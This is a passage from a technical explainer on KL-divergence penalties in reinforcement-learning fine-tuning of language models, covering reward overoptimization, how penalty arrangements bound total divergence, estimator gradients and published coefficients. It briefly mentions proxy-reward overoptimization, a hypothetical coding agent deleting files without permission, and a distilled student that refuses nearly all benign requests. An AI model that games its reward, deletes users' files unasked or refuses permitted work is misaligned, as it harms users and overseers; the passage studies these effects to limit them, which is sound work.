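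Their models were from the GPT-3 family, but later work has found similar curves elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

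Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the useful amount of divergence depends on the data behind the proxy. In their theoretical model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and the policy learns about these rewards only through M pairwise comparisons. The gain in true reward is then at most

σ√(2 · min(D, log(1 + 2M))).

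Once D passes log(1 + 2M), further divergence can't raise this ceiling, because the comparisons contain no more information about which responses are good. For 300,000 comparisons, this threshold is 13.3 nats, which a text diverging at 0.01 nats per token reaches after 1,330 tokens. Ten times as much data would raise the threshold by 2.3 nats, or 230 tokens at the same rate.

Real reward models generalize from one response to similar ones, which this model doesn't account for, so 13.3 nats is not a reliable threshold in practice. But the predicted dependence on data held up well when Aouad and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew in line with √(log M), much more slowly than √M. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted texts from a fixed policy rather than training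 new policies, so the result has yet to be tested on the methods that Gao and colleagues found much less efficient.

### Probability is not harm

A limit on KL does not distinguish between events that have the same base probability. Suppose that a coding agent's base policy deletes files without asking in 1% of the conversations where it could. Making it do so every time takes 4.6 nats. Always answering in French, as in the earlier example, is harmless but takes 6.9 nats, and a thorough but innocent change of writing style could take hundreds. Gao and colleagues note more generally that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the reward, while small, well-targeted ones can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL. In an environment, a single changed action can also lead to situations that the base policy would rarely have met.

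To turn a total divergence into a limit on harm, one needs to know how likely each harmful event is under the base policy and how bad it would be. The probability is hard to measure for rare events. If 10,000 sampled conversations contain no unauthorized deletion, the base probability could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). Raising that probability to 1 takes 8.1 nats. A policy that diverges by 0.01 nats per token accumulates that much in 810 tokens.

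## Penalty coefficients and budgets: when the total grows with length

Whether training produces totals like these depends on how it adds up rewards and penalties. If it sums the penalty over a text and gives one bounded reward for the whole text, the limit on total divergence is the same at any length. The standard arrangement is often called a fixed per-token penalty, which is misleading in this case because it suggests that each extra token permits more divergence. The limit does grow with length if the agent earns reward at every step, if training averages the penalty over tokens, or if designers cap the divergence at each step instead of penalizing it.

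### Four bounds

Suppose that an episode earns a single reward between 0 and R_max, and that training maximizes the average reward minus βD, where D is the total divergence. The base policy has no divergence from itself, so it scores at least 0. A tuned policy scores at most R_max − βD. If the tuned policy does no worse than the base on this objective, R_max − βD can't be negative, and so

D ≤ R_max/β.

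This limit doesn't depend on the number of steps. With a maximum reward of 1 and β = 0.2, the total KL is at most 5 nats, whether the text has 100 tokens or 100,000. Training from human feedback usually uses this setup. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a reward-model score at the end of the text and a KL penalty distributed across the tokens. Distributing the penalty doesn't change its sum, and Lambert's sample code adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens before comparing the two models.

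The bound applies only if the trained policy scores at least as well as the base on the penalized objective. At the exact optimum, the total is lower still. For β = 0.2 and any reward between 0 and 1, it is at most 2.42 nats. It reaches that maximum when the reward is always 0 or 1 and the base policy earns 1 about 2.7% of the time.

If the agent can earn up to R_max at every step, its reward for the episode can reach T·R_max. The same argument then gives

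D ≤ T·R_max/β.

Averaging the penalty has the same effect for a different reason. With a single reward and a penalty of β·D/T, a policy that does no worse than the base satisfies β·D/T ≤ R_max, which again gives D ≤ T·R_max/β. Averaging over T tokens is equivalent to dividing β by T, so each nat is penalized less in a longer text. Averaging also encourages padding. A policy that diverges by 5 nats in its first 100 tokens averages 0.05 nats per token, but if it adds 900 tokens that follow the base policy exactly, the average falls to 0.005.

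With a hard cap of ε nats at every step, the chain rule gives D ≤ Tε, whatever the reward.

The table shows these limits for a maximum reward of 1, β = 0.2 and a cap of 0.05 nats.

| Arrangement | Limit on the total | 100 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed penalty, one reward per episode | R_max/β | 5 | 5 |
| Summed penalty, reward at every step | T·R_max/β | 500 | 50,000 |
| Averaged penalty, one reward per episode | T·R_max/β | 500 | 50,000 |
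| Hard cap at every step | Tε | 5 | 500 |

### A worked example

These are upper limits, and a policy might stay far below them. But growth with length is easy to produce. Suppose that an agent acts for 100 steps, and at each step it can take an action that the base policy takes 1% of the time. The action earns a reward of 1 and has no effect on later steps. With β = 0.2 and a summed penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the action's weight by exp(1/0.2), or about 148. That gives it a weight of 1.48 against 0.99 for everything else, so the agent takes it about 60% of the time. The divergence at each step is

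0.6 · log(0.6/0.01) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.99) ≈ 2.09 nats,

which adds up to 209 nats over 100 steps and 20,900 over 10,000.

The agent's average reward is 60 and its average penalty is 42, which leaves 18, compared with 1 for the base policy. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, study this kind of objective, with a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and a summed penalty. They show that in a deterministic environment, reward minus penalty at the optimum is the same for every possible episode. In this example it is always 18.1. If the agent takes the action all 100 times, the reward is 100 and the penalty is 82. If it never takes the action, the reward is 0 and the penalty is −18, because the tuned policy makes such an episode less likely than the base policy does.

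Now suppose that the coefficient stays at 0.2 but the agent gets a single reward of 1 for taking the action at the last step. The optimal policy takes it 60% of the time at that step, and the total KL divergence is 2.09 nats. If the single reward is instead the fraction of steps on which the agent took the action, each action is worth only 0.01. The optimal policy then raises the action's probability from 1% to 1.05%, and the total over 100 steps is about 0.001 nats. If training also averages the penalty over the steps, both reward and penalty are divided by 100, and the optimum is again 60% at each step and 209 nats in total.

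### Rewards without a maximum

Reward models trained on human preferences usually have no fixed maximum, so R_max/β gives no number. The same argument still shows that D is at most the gain in average reward divided by β. For a sub-Gaussian reward, the gain is at most σ√(2D), and combining the two gives

D ≤ 2σ²/β².

If the reward is exactly normal under the base policy, with variance σ², the optimal policy's total KL divergence is σ²/(2β²), a quarter of the limit 2σ²/β². Halving β therefore quadruples the total, but only doubles the limit for a bounded reward.

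With a normally distributed reward and σ = 1, Ziegler and colleagues' coefficient of 0.1 for news summaries would put the optimal KL divergence at 50 nats. Their coefficient of 0.03 for Reddit posts would put it at 556 nats, or more than 7 per token in a 75-token summary. The average summary would then have to score 33 standard deviations above the base policy's average. Real reward models probably can't give scores that high, so their actual maximum matters more here than the formula.

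The optimal total can also grow with length through σ, even when a text receives only a single score at the end. If that score is a sum of independent contributions from m tokens, σ² is proportional to m, and so is the optimal total, as it would be with a reward at every step.

### Choosing the total instead of the price

A fixed coefficient sets the penalty per nat, but the total divergence still depends on the reward. Designers can instead choose the total and adjust the coefficient to reach it. This makes most sense if the coefficient affects only the total divergence, as Gao and colleagues' results suggested. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given divergence, though training may take more steps to reach that divergence.

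The adaptive controller used by Ziegler and colleagues adjusts β during training:

error = (current KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

With a target of 10 nats and a current divergence of 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 13 nats the error would be 0.3, but the limit reduces it to 0.2 and β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one update. Doubling β therefore takes at least 35 updates, which is quick compared with a full run of about 1,950 batches. For vivid descriptions, Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 6 nats instead of 10.

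The divergence can exceed this target while β adjusts. If it falls below the target, the controller lowers β until the policy moves further from the base policy. So the policy tends to diverge by the full target amount, even if the last few nats add little reward.

Later methods adjust the penalty coefficient β or the KL budget case by case. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts β in a method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each pair, it raises β slightly, lowers it slightly or leaves it unchanged, and it carries the batch average into the next training step. In *ARES*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) set the KL budget according to problem difficulty, as part of a system meant to answer easy problems briefly and explore more on hard ones.

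A hard episode limit is stricter than any of these, because the policy can't exceed it at any point in training. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) built a policy network that takes the limit as an input and always keeps its divergence from the base policy within that limit. They raised the limit gradually during training. They define the divergence as the highest total over all possible sequences of observations, so the limit holds however the environment responds.

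### Where an optimizer spends its budget

The best policy within an episode budget has the same form as before, with the base reweighted by exp(reward/β), but β is now set so that the total divergence equals the budget. β also measures how much reward one more nat of divergence would add. At the optimum, a little more divergence would add the same reward at every step where the policy differs from the base. Otherwise, the policy could improve by shifting some divergence from a step where it adds less reward to one where it adds more.

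In the example with 100 identical steps, this means splitting the budget evenly. A budget of 10 nats allows 0.1 nats per step, which raises the action's probability from 1% to 8% and the average reward to about 8. Making the action certain at one step takes 4.6 nats, so the same budget could instead make it certain at two steps and more likely at a third, for an average reward of little more than 3.

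The result changes a lot when one action affects everything that follows. Suppose the agent also has an opening move that the base policy makes once in a million episodes, and that after it the agent earns 1 at every step with no further divergence. With 10 nats the agent can make this move 76% of the time, for an average total reward of about 76 over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps the average is about 760, while spreading the same 10 nats evenly across the steps earns only 27. Longer episodes make it more attractive to use the budget at the start, because the move's reward grows with the length of the episode while the divergence it requires stays the same.

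### How each limit fails

A fixed coefficient fails when some strategy earns far more reward than the designers expected. At β = 0.2, making the opening move certain adds 13.8 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 2.8, but yields a reward of 100. β would have to be about 11 to keep the move's probability below 1%. But with β that high, the optimal policy raises the probability of an ordinary action with a reward of 1 from 1% to only 1.1%, so the agent learns almost nothing useful.

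Cohen and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a language model to hold a conversation. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, it could ignore the fixed per-token penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never started to learn, so they adopted a hard episode budget instead. This was one task, and many published recipes use a fixed coefficient successfully, but the arithmetic suggests that the problem should get worse as the rewards available in an episode grow.

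An adaptive coefficient rises in response to the large reward, but it doesn't prevent the behaviour. If the opening move is the only source of reward, a controller with a target of 10 nats raises β from 0.2 to about 6.7 and settles there, and the agent makes the move 76% of the time. A hard budget of 10 nats allows the same behaviour. Any limit that applies only to the total lets a policy use all of it in one burst, and in Cohen and colleagues' experiment the agent used a large share of its budget in its first few replies.

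A per-step cap prevents such bursts but lets small deviations add up. With a cap of 0.01 nats, an action with a base probability of one in a million can have a probability of at most 0.16% at any one step. If the agent keeps the action at that maximum for 1,000 steps, it has a 79% chance of taking it at least once, compared with 0.1% for the base policy.

Designers can impose both limits. Adding an episode budget of 2 nats to the cap in this example reduces the 79% to at most 39%, the highest probability that 2 nats allow for an event with a base probability of one in 1,000. The effect of the budget still depends on what counts as an episode. An agent that starts afresh every hour with a new budget of 2 nats can use 48 nats in a day, and if it keeps notes from one hour to the next, those hours are effectively one long episode. In their theoretical results, Cohen and colleagues avoid this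 problem by applying the limit to the agent's whole lifetime. They also advise people who fine-tune language models to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

### Coefficients in published recipes

Published coefficients are hard to compare because their effect depends on the scale of the reward and on how the penalty adds up. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, subtracts β times the log ratio for the whole response, so the penalty is summed over its tokens. The difference between the reward model's scores for two responses is the predicted log odds that a labeler will prefer the first to the second. A response that scores 1 higher than another therefore has a predicted chance of about 73% of being preferred, and at the paper's β of 0.02, that gain offsets the penalty for a log ratio of 50 nats.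 Coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were between 0.01 and 0.02.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) puts the reward on the last token and a penalty on every token, so the total penalty is again a sum over tokens. A lower coefficient helped when training with 70-billion-parameter reward models but not with smaller ones. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxy reward models remain reliable at higher divergence. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, applies a coefficient of 0.1 to the log ratio of the whole output, so its penalty is also a sum over tokens.

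Many recent recipes use GRPO, which scores several answers to the same question against each other. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method with a KL penalty averaged over the tokens of each answer, and *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) does the same for a web agent. The bound for averaged penalties does not apply directly to these recipes, because GRPO also divides the reward term by the length of the answer. If all answers are equally long, the common factor cancels, and each nat of KL offsets about as much reward as it would under a summed penalty.

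*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) writes its penalty for whole outputs and doesn't divide it by length. It also warns that adding the penalty to the reward at each token, as the older method PPO does, penalizes the cumulative divergence and may therefore discourage long answers. This concern is reasonable because, at β = 0.02 and 0.01 nats per token, the penalty on a 5,000-token text is 1, which equals the reward for a correct answer under a 0/1 reward. A limit on total divergence that doesn't grow with length forces a model to diverge less per token as its answers get longer, or to write shorter ones.

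| Source | Coefficient | How the penalty adds up | Longest text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 0.03 and 0.1 | Summed | 75 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 0.02 | Summed | About 1,000 |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models | Summed | 1,024 |
| *DeepSeekMath* | 0.04 | Averaged, along with the reward term | 1,024 |
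| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | Summed, as written | 32,768, later 65,536 |

At a coefficient of 0.001, each unit of reward offsets 1,000 nats under a summed penalty. DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so this limit applies only between replacements. *Through the Valley* (2025), a study of small reasoning models, uses a lower coefficient of 0.0001, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Even if the penalty is summed, a correct answer offsets 10,000 nats, more than one per token. GRPO usually also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers, which multiplies a 0/1 reward by about two or more and weakens the penalty further.

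*DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to reason with tools, and *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) set the coefficient to zero, which removes the limit. *Financial Numerical Prediction and Allocation as Token Generation* (2026) argues that a penalty for leaving the reference model works against the reward in short, structured tasks. It instead limits each update relative to the policy that generated the training data, which does not limit how far the model can move over many updates.

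## Token-level and sequence-level penalties in language-model training

Two training runs can use the same β and add up the same per-token divergences, yet push a model in different directions because they estimate the penalty's gradient differently. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise the penalty fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. A sequence-level gradient includes each token's effect on the divergence of all later tokens, which a token-level gradient leaves out. PPO normally uses the sequence-level gradient, and GRPO uses a token-level one.

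### Deriving the two gradients

Let ℓ_t = log( p(a_t | h_t) / b(a_t | h_t) ) be the log ratio at step t, and let g_t be the gradient of log p(a_t | h_t), the direction that makes the chosen token more likely. The log ratio of a whole text is L = ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_T, and the total divergence D is the average of L over texts sampled from the tuned policy.

A change in the parameters affects D in two ways, because it changes which texts the policy writes and also the log ratio of each text. With G = g_1 + … + g_T, the product rule gives

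∇D = E[ L · G ] + E[ ∇L ].

The base policy is fixed, so ∇L equals G. G averages to zero because probabilities always sum to one, so a change that makes some texts more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. Only the E[L · G] term remains.

Multiplying out L · G produces a term ℓ_k · g_t for every pair of steps. If k comes before t, then ℓ_k is already fixed when the policy chooses token t, and g_t averages to zero given the history, so the term vanishes. The sequence-level gradient is therefore

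∇D = E[ Σ (ℓ_t + ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_T) · g_t ].

Each token's weight is the sum of its own log ratio and all later ones. The token-level gradient instead takes the histories as given and adds up the gradients of the per-step divergences. The same argument applied to one token at a time gives

E[ Σ ℓ_t · g_t ].

Tang and Munos call this a partial gradient, since it lacks every term in which an earlier token affects a later divergence.

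Suppose the tuned and base policies both open a text with A or B at even odds. They are identical after A but diverge by 2 nats after B, so their KL divergence over the whole text is 1 nat. The log ratio of the opening is zero in either case, so the token-level gradient doesn't change the odds of A and B. It only moves the tuned policy closer to the base after B. The sequence-level gradient does this too, but it also makes B less likely, because the policies diverge after it.

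If the divergence penalty is the only objective, both gradients are zero once the tuned policy matches the base, but adding a reward can make them lead to very different policies. Suppose a model makes ten choices between two options and earns a reward of 1 only if all ten are right. The base gets each choice right half the time, and β is 0.2. The optimal policy for the summed penalty succeeds 13% of the time, with a total divergence from the base of 0.5 nats. Training with the token-level gradient converges to a policy that succeeds 92% of the time, with a total divergence of 6.2 nats.

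At each choice, the token-level gradient weighs nearly the whole reward against the penalty for only one step, about 0.13. Each choice therefore looks worthwhile, but the ten penalties add up to 1.25, which is more than the reward. The policy ends up scoring worse than the base policy on the penalized objective, so the R_max/β limit on total KL divergence (5 nats here) no longer applies.

The term "per-token penalty" doesn't specify which gradient a program uses. Brown and colleagues describe the penalty as a negative reward at every token. A reinforcement-learning method credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so an undiscounted method adds up the later penalties and recovers the sequence-level gradient.

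### Estimating the penalty from one token

An exact per-step divergence requires both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, put typical vocabularies at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, and storing that many numbers for every position takes a lot of memory. Most programs therefore look only at the token that the policy actually wrote. Two estimators are common, both from a blog post by the researcher John Schulman:

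k1 = log(p/b)

k3 = log(p/b) + b/p − 1

where p and b are the probabilities that the tuned and base policies gave to that token. Under the tuned policy b/p averages 1, so the extra part of k3 averages zero and both estimators have the KL divergence as their average.

In the earlier yes/no example, the base policy outputs "no" 10% of the time and the tuned policy 50%. A sampled "yes" gives k1 = −0.59 and a "no" gives 1.61, while k3 gives 0.21 and 0.81. Both average 0.51 nats, but k3 varies less and is never negative, which makes it attractive for measuring a divergence. It can still become very large when the tuned policy samples an output to which it assigns a much lower probability than the base does.

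A program can subtract either estimator's value from the reward as a plain number, or include the estimate in the loss, the quantity that the training software differentiates. The choice matters because the software treats the sampled text as fixed when it differentiates the estimate, so it misses how the parameters affect which texts get sampled. The gradient can therefore be wrong even when the estimate of the divergence is correct.

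The table shows the average pull on the network's score for "no" under each arrangement. A positive number means a pull back toward the base.

| Arrangement | Tuned policy says "no" 50% of the time | Tuned policy says "no" 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.15 | −0.40 |

Putting k1 in the reward weights each text's gradient by its log ratio, as the derivation above requires. It is the only one of the four whose average gradient is the gradient of KL(p ‖ b).

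Putting k1 in the loss does not change the average gradient, because the derivative of log(p/b) is g_t, which averages to zero. The term only adds noise, and raising β adds more.

With k3 in the loss, the derivative is g_t · (1 − b/p). The g_t term again averages to zero. The other term, −g_t · b/p, comes from the part of k3 that was added to reduce noise, and it provides all of the restraint. Its weight b/p turns an average over the tuned policy's tokens into an average over the base's, so the expected gradient is that of KL(b ‖ p), the divergence in the opposite direction.

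This isn't the gradient of KL(b ‖ p) over whole texts either, because the histories still come from the tuned policy. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) makes the same point about distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher.

Putting k3 in the reward gives the gradient of KL(p ‖ b) minus the gradient of KL(b ‖ p). Close to the base, the two gradients nearly cancel, so the penalty does little to restrain the policy when training starts. Further away, the difference can turn negative and push the policy away from the base. For instance, when the policy answers "no" 90% of the time, k3 is 5.8 for a "yes" and 1.3 for a "no", so the penalty is larger for the reply the base prefers.

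The two arrangements that pull toward the base, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, also differ when a policy has nearly stopped giving an answer. If the tuned policy says "no" 99.9% of the time, the pull from k1 in the reward falls to 0.009, while the pull from k3 in the loss is 0.90. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) prove more generally that the gradient of KL(p ‖ b) can almost vanish while the two distributions are far apart, but the gradient of KL(b ‖ p) can't. However, nearly all of that 0.90 comes from the one sample in a thousand that is a "yes", so a program that samples only a few replies would usually get almost none of it.

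### Tests of the estimators

Tang and Munos first tried these arrangements on a policy with 100 possible outputs, small enough to compute the exact gradient. With k1 in the loss and no reward, the divergence grew during training because random updates carried the policy away from the reference. With a reward and k3 in the loss, the policy converged, but to the optimum for KL(b ‖ p), in which each output has probability

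β · b(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the yes/no example with a reward of 1 for "no" and β = 0.455, this formula gives "no" a probability of 62%, compared with 50% under the intended penalty. At half that β it gives 80% instead of 90%. The same coefficient can therefore be looser or stricter than intended.

The difference mattered less when Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on math problems. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and a correct gradient produced similar rewards at each level of divergence. They suspect that this is because the policy stayed close to the base, where the two directions of KL are almost equal. With k1 in the loss, the model diverged most from the base for a given reward, as one would expect without a working penalty.

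The difference was larger in distillation, where an 8-billion-parameter model had to match one with 70 billion parameters and started far from it. Differentiating k3 reduced KL(p ‖ b) only slightly. A correct token-level gradient was effective at reducing it, and sequence-level gradients reduced it faster, particularly when a baseline was subtracted to lower the noise.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared the four arrangements more broadly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. They then tested the stable models on two sets of math problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training had not covered.

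Training with k3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely at every β. Training with k1 in the loss was unstable at some values of β with Qwen and at all values except 0.1 with Llama. Shah and colleagues offer the added noise as a potential explanation for this instability, which fits the derivation. The other two arrangements, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, were stable.

Of these two, k1 in the reward did better for both models. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its scores were on average 6.2% higher in relative terms than those for k3 in the loss on the math tests and 19.1% higher on the science questions. For Llama, the relative gain was larger in math (15.9%) than in science (3.7%), so the results did not consistently show a greater advantage outside the training domain.

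The correct gradient has two parts, one from putting an estimator in the reward and one from putting it in the loss, so using k3 in both places should fix the gradient. Another test supports this. At β = 0.1, Qwen trained with k3 in both places outperformed Qwen trained with k3 in the loss alone, and had the best science scores of any arrangement.

These results don't show that the improvement comes from counting later tokens. Moving from k3 in the loss to k1 in the reward also changes the direction of the KL, and the same β doesn't guarantee an equally strong pull toward the base. An estimator called k2, half the square of the log ratio, could separate the effect of KL direction from that of counting later tokens. Its average isn't the KL divergence, but its derivative is ℓ_t · g_t, so putting it in the loss gives the correct token-level gradient of KL(p ‖ b). Shah and colleagues left k2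 out because they limited the study to estimators whose average is the KL divergence. In their measurements, neither the variety of the policies' outputs nor the policies' distance from the base explained the difference in scores.

The same two arrangements remained stable in asynchronous training, where the model learns from texts generated by earlier versions of itself. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle with three amounts of delay. Training became unstable without a penalty or with either faulty arrangement. None of the four gradients is exactly right in this setting, because the texts do not come from the current policy.

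### The case for ignoring later tokens

The sequence-level gradient is the correct one for the summed penalty, but it is noisier than the token-level one. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the worst cases. If each log ratio and each g_t is bounded, the token-level estimate is a sum of T bounded products, so its size is at most proportional to T and its variance to T². The sequence-level estimate multiplies one sum of T terms by another, which raises these limits to T² and T⁴. When texts grow from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the limit on variance rises 100-fold for the token-level estimate and 10,000-fold for the sequence-level estimate.

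Typical noise may be far below these limits, so Fu and colleagues also trained a small network to move a point along a line toward a target by imitating teachers. They varied a discount γ, which multiplies a log ratio k steps ahead by γ^k, so that γ = 0 gives the token-level gradient and γ = 1 the sequence-level one. In several runs, the variance stayed at least ten times higher at high γ than at low γ. The point consistently moved toward the target with γ = 0 but often drifted the wrong way with γ = 1.

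Tang and Munos's large models learned fastest from sequence-level gradients, which seems to contradict this result. But they reduced the noise by comparing several answers to each prompt, and the toy experiment provides little evidence of how much noise remains when a language model is trained that way. Intermediate values of γ are also possible. At γ = 0.99, a log ratio 100 tokens ahead counts for 37% of its full value, and one 1,000 tokens ahead counts for almost nothing. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) accepts intermediate values as a compromise but notes that any γ below 1 changes the average gradient as well as the noise.

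Zhang and Ba argue that, for reasoning models and agents, penalizing each token for all later divergence doesn't help when the text is long and the reward reliable. In their main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer questions with a search engine. The model averaged 31.2% accuracy over seven datasets when trained with GRPO, which used a token-level penalty, and 10.6% when trained with WARP, which uses a sequence-level penalty. Zhang and Ba take this as confirmation, but GRPO and WARP are different algorithms, so the gap could have other causes.

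The paper also tested an estimator that computes the divergence exactly over the 32 most likely tokens and samples only from the rest. Replacing k3 with this estimator raised accuracy from 34.8% to 42.3%. Both versions used a token-level gradient, a penalty in the direction KL(b ‖ p), and a reference policy that moves slowly during training. In the direction KL(p ‖ b), the new estimator reached only 36.4%, but it caught up when combined with a term that kept the policy's outputs varied. In this task, k3's reversed direction therefore did not hurt accuracy, and much of the problem came from estimating the divergence from a single sampled token.

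Counting divergence at later tokens can also favor undesirable text. Strauss and colleagues show that, in distillation, the sequence-level gradient acts like a token-level gradient toward an altered teacher. This teacher multiplies each token's probability by exp(−d), where d is the divergence between student and teacher after that token, and then normalizes. A token followed by 5 nats of divergence is therefore down-weighted by a factor of about 148 relative to one followed by none. This favors openings after which the two models already agree, even if the original teacher would rarely choose them. Ending the text is the extreme case, because it leaves no later tokens on which the models could diverge.

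They tested this by distilling an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into one with 1.7 billion parameters, using 6,000 prompts, half of them harmful and half benign. The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests. With the sequence-level gradient, the student came to refuse nearly all of them, while with token-level gradients its refusal rates moved toward the teacher's. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the models disagree little about how to finish one, whereas a helpful answer leaves much more room for disagreement. (The same bias can speed up learning if the opening on which the models agree also leads to correct answers.)

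Unlike a distilled student, a policy trained on reward with a KL penalty starts as a copy of the base, so at first no opening leads to more divergence than another. The bias could appear later if training changes long answers more than short refusals, but these experiments don't test that. In distillation, a student that matches its teacher perfectly is at the minimum with or without the future terms in the gradient, so including them mostly affects how the student gets there. In penalized training, the future terms are part of the objective, so dropping them changes the policy that training moves toward, as in the example with ten choices.

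### Short answers, long answers and GRPO

The future terms also determine whether a penalty discourages length. Suppose a model has written 100 tokens and can either stop or write 900 more, with a divergence of 0.01 nats per token. Continuing adds 9 nats, so a sequence-level gradient with β = 0.04 penalizes the decision to continue by 0.36. A token-level gradient does not include this penalty because it compares only the two policies' probabilities of stopping at that point. DeepSeek-AI kept the penalty out of the reward to avoid discouraging length in this way.

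GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* introduced it, samples G answers to each question and maximizes

(1/G) · Σ (1/T_i) · Σ [ ρ_{i,t} · A_i − β · k3_{i,t} ]

where the outer sum runs over the answers and the inner one over the T_i tokens of answer i. A_i is the answer's advantage, meaning its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. ρ_{i,t} is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. (The full formula also limits how much a change in ρ can count.) The estimator is k3, and it sits in the loss.

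Suppose a short and a long answer to the same question are both correct and have an advantage of 1. Each diverges from the base policy by 0.01 nats per token, and β is 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total divergence (nats) | 1 | 10 |
| Summed penalty | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Reward of 1 minus the summed penalty | 0.96 | 0.60 |
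| Penalty averaged over the answer | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| GRPO's weight on each token's reward term | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |
| GRPO's weight on each token's penalty term | β/100 | β/1,000 |

If the program subtracts the summed penalty from the reward, the short answer scores 0.36 higher, and training favors brevity even though both answers are correct. With GRPO, the averaged penalties are equal, so the long answer isn't penalized for its length. Removing the factor 1/T_i would not restore the length penalty, because k3 in the loss gives a token-level gradient, which ignores how each token affects the penalties on later tokens.

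The factor does change how much each token counts. A token in the short answer gets ten times the weight of one in the long answer, for both reward and penalty. The balance between the two is unchanged within an answer, but a nat of divergence in the short answer counts ten times as much as one in the long answer. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* notes that when answers vary in length, a token average is a length-weighted divergence and not a fixed multiple of the sequence-level one.

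Shah and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by dividing by the number of tokens in the whole batch. If the batch were just these two answers, every token would have a weight of 1/1,100. The long answer would then carry ten elevenths of the weight in the penalty that pulls the model back toward the base, whereas GRPO gives each answer the same total weight.

These counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If one tokenizer splits an answer into 1,000 tokens and another into 1,300, a total of 10 nats is 0.01 nats per token with the first and about 0.008 with the second. Per-token figures from different model families are therefore not directly comparable. Totals avoid most of this problem, but a model can usually produce the same string from several different token sequences, and a policy that changes only which sequence it uses adds divergence without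 changing the text.

A tuned model and its base normally share a tokenizer, so their probabilities can be compared token by token. Distillation often pairs models with different tokenizers, and the exact token-level KL then can't be computed directly. *SimpleOPD* (2026) therefore compares the models only where their tokenizers split the text in the same places. Ignoring the mismatch can hurt the student's performance. In one experiment by Fu and colleagues, the student and teacher tokenizers split the tag that marks the start of the model's reasoning in different ways, so the teacher gave a low probability to a piece of a tag that it would have written itself. Leaving such special tokens out of the comparison raised the student's average score on five math benchmarks from 36.4 to 40.7.

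## Where the divergence falls within a generated text

A model that diverges from its base by 10 nats over 1,000 tokens averages 0.01 nats per token. The divergence could be 0.01 nats at every token, or 2 nats at each of five tokens and none at the other 995. In the first case, a token with a base probability of 1% can rise to at most 2.7% at any one position. In the second, it can reach 58% at each of the five. Both cases have the same total, so the same limits apply to changes in whole texts, but someone who compared the two models at a few random positions would probably miss all five of the tokens where they differ in the second case.

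### Sparse changes in reasoning models

*Sparse but Critical* measures where in a generated text reinforcement learning changes a model's predictions. The Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on mathematics and rewarded for correct final answers. One was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, and the other with SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained recipe. The trained models answered each problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, 32 times. At every token of these answers, the team compared the trained model's next-token distribution with the base model's.

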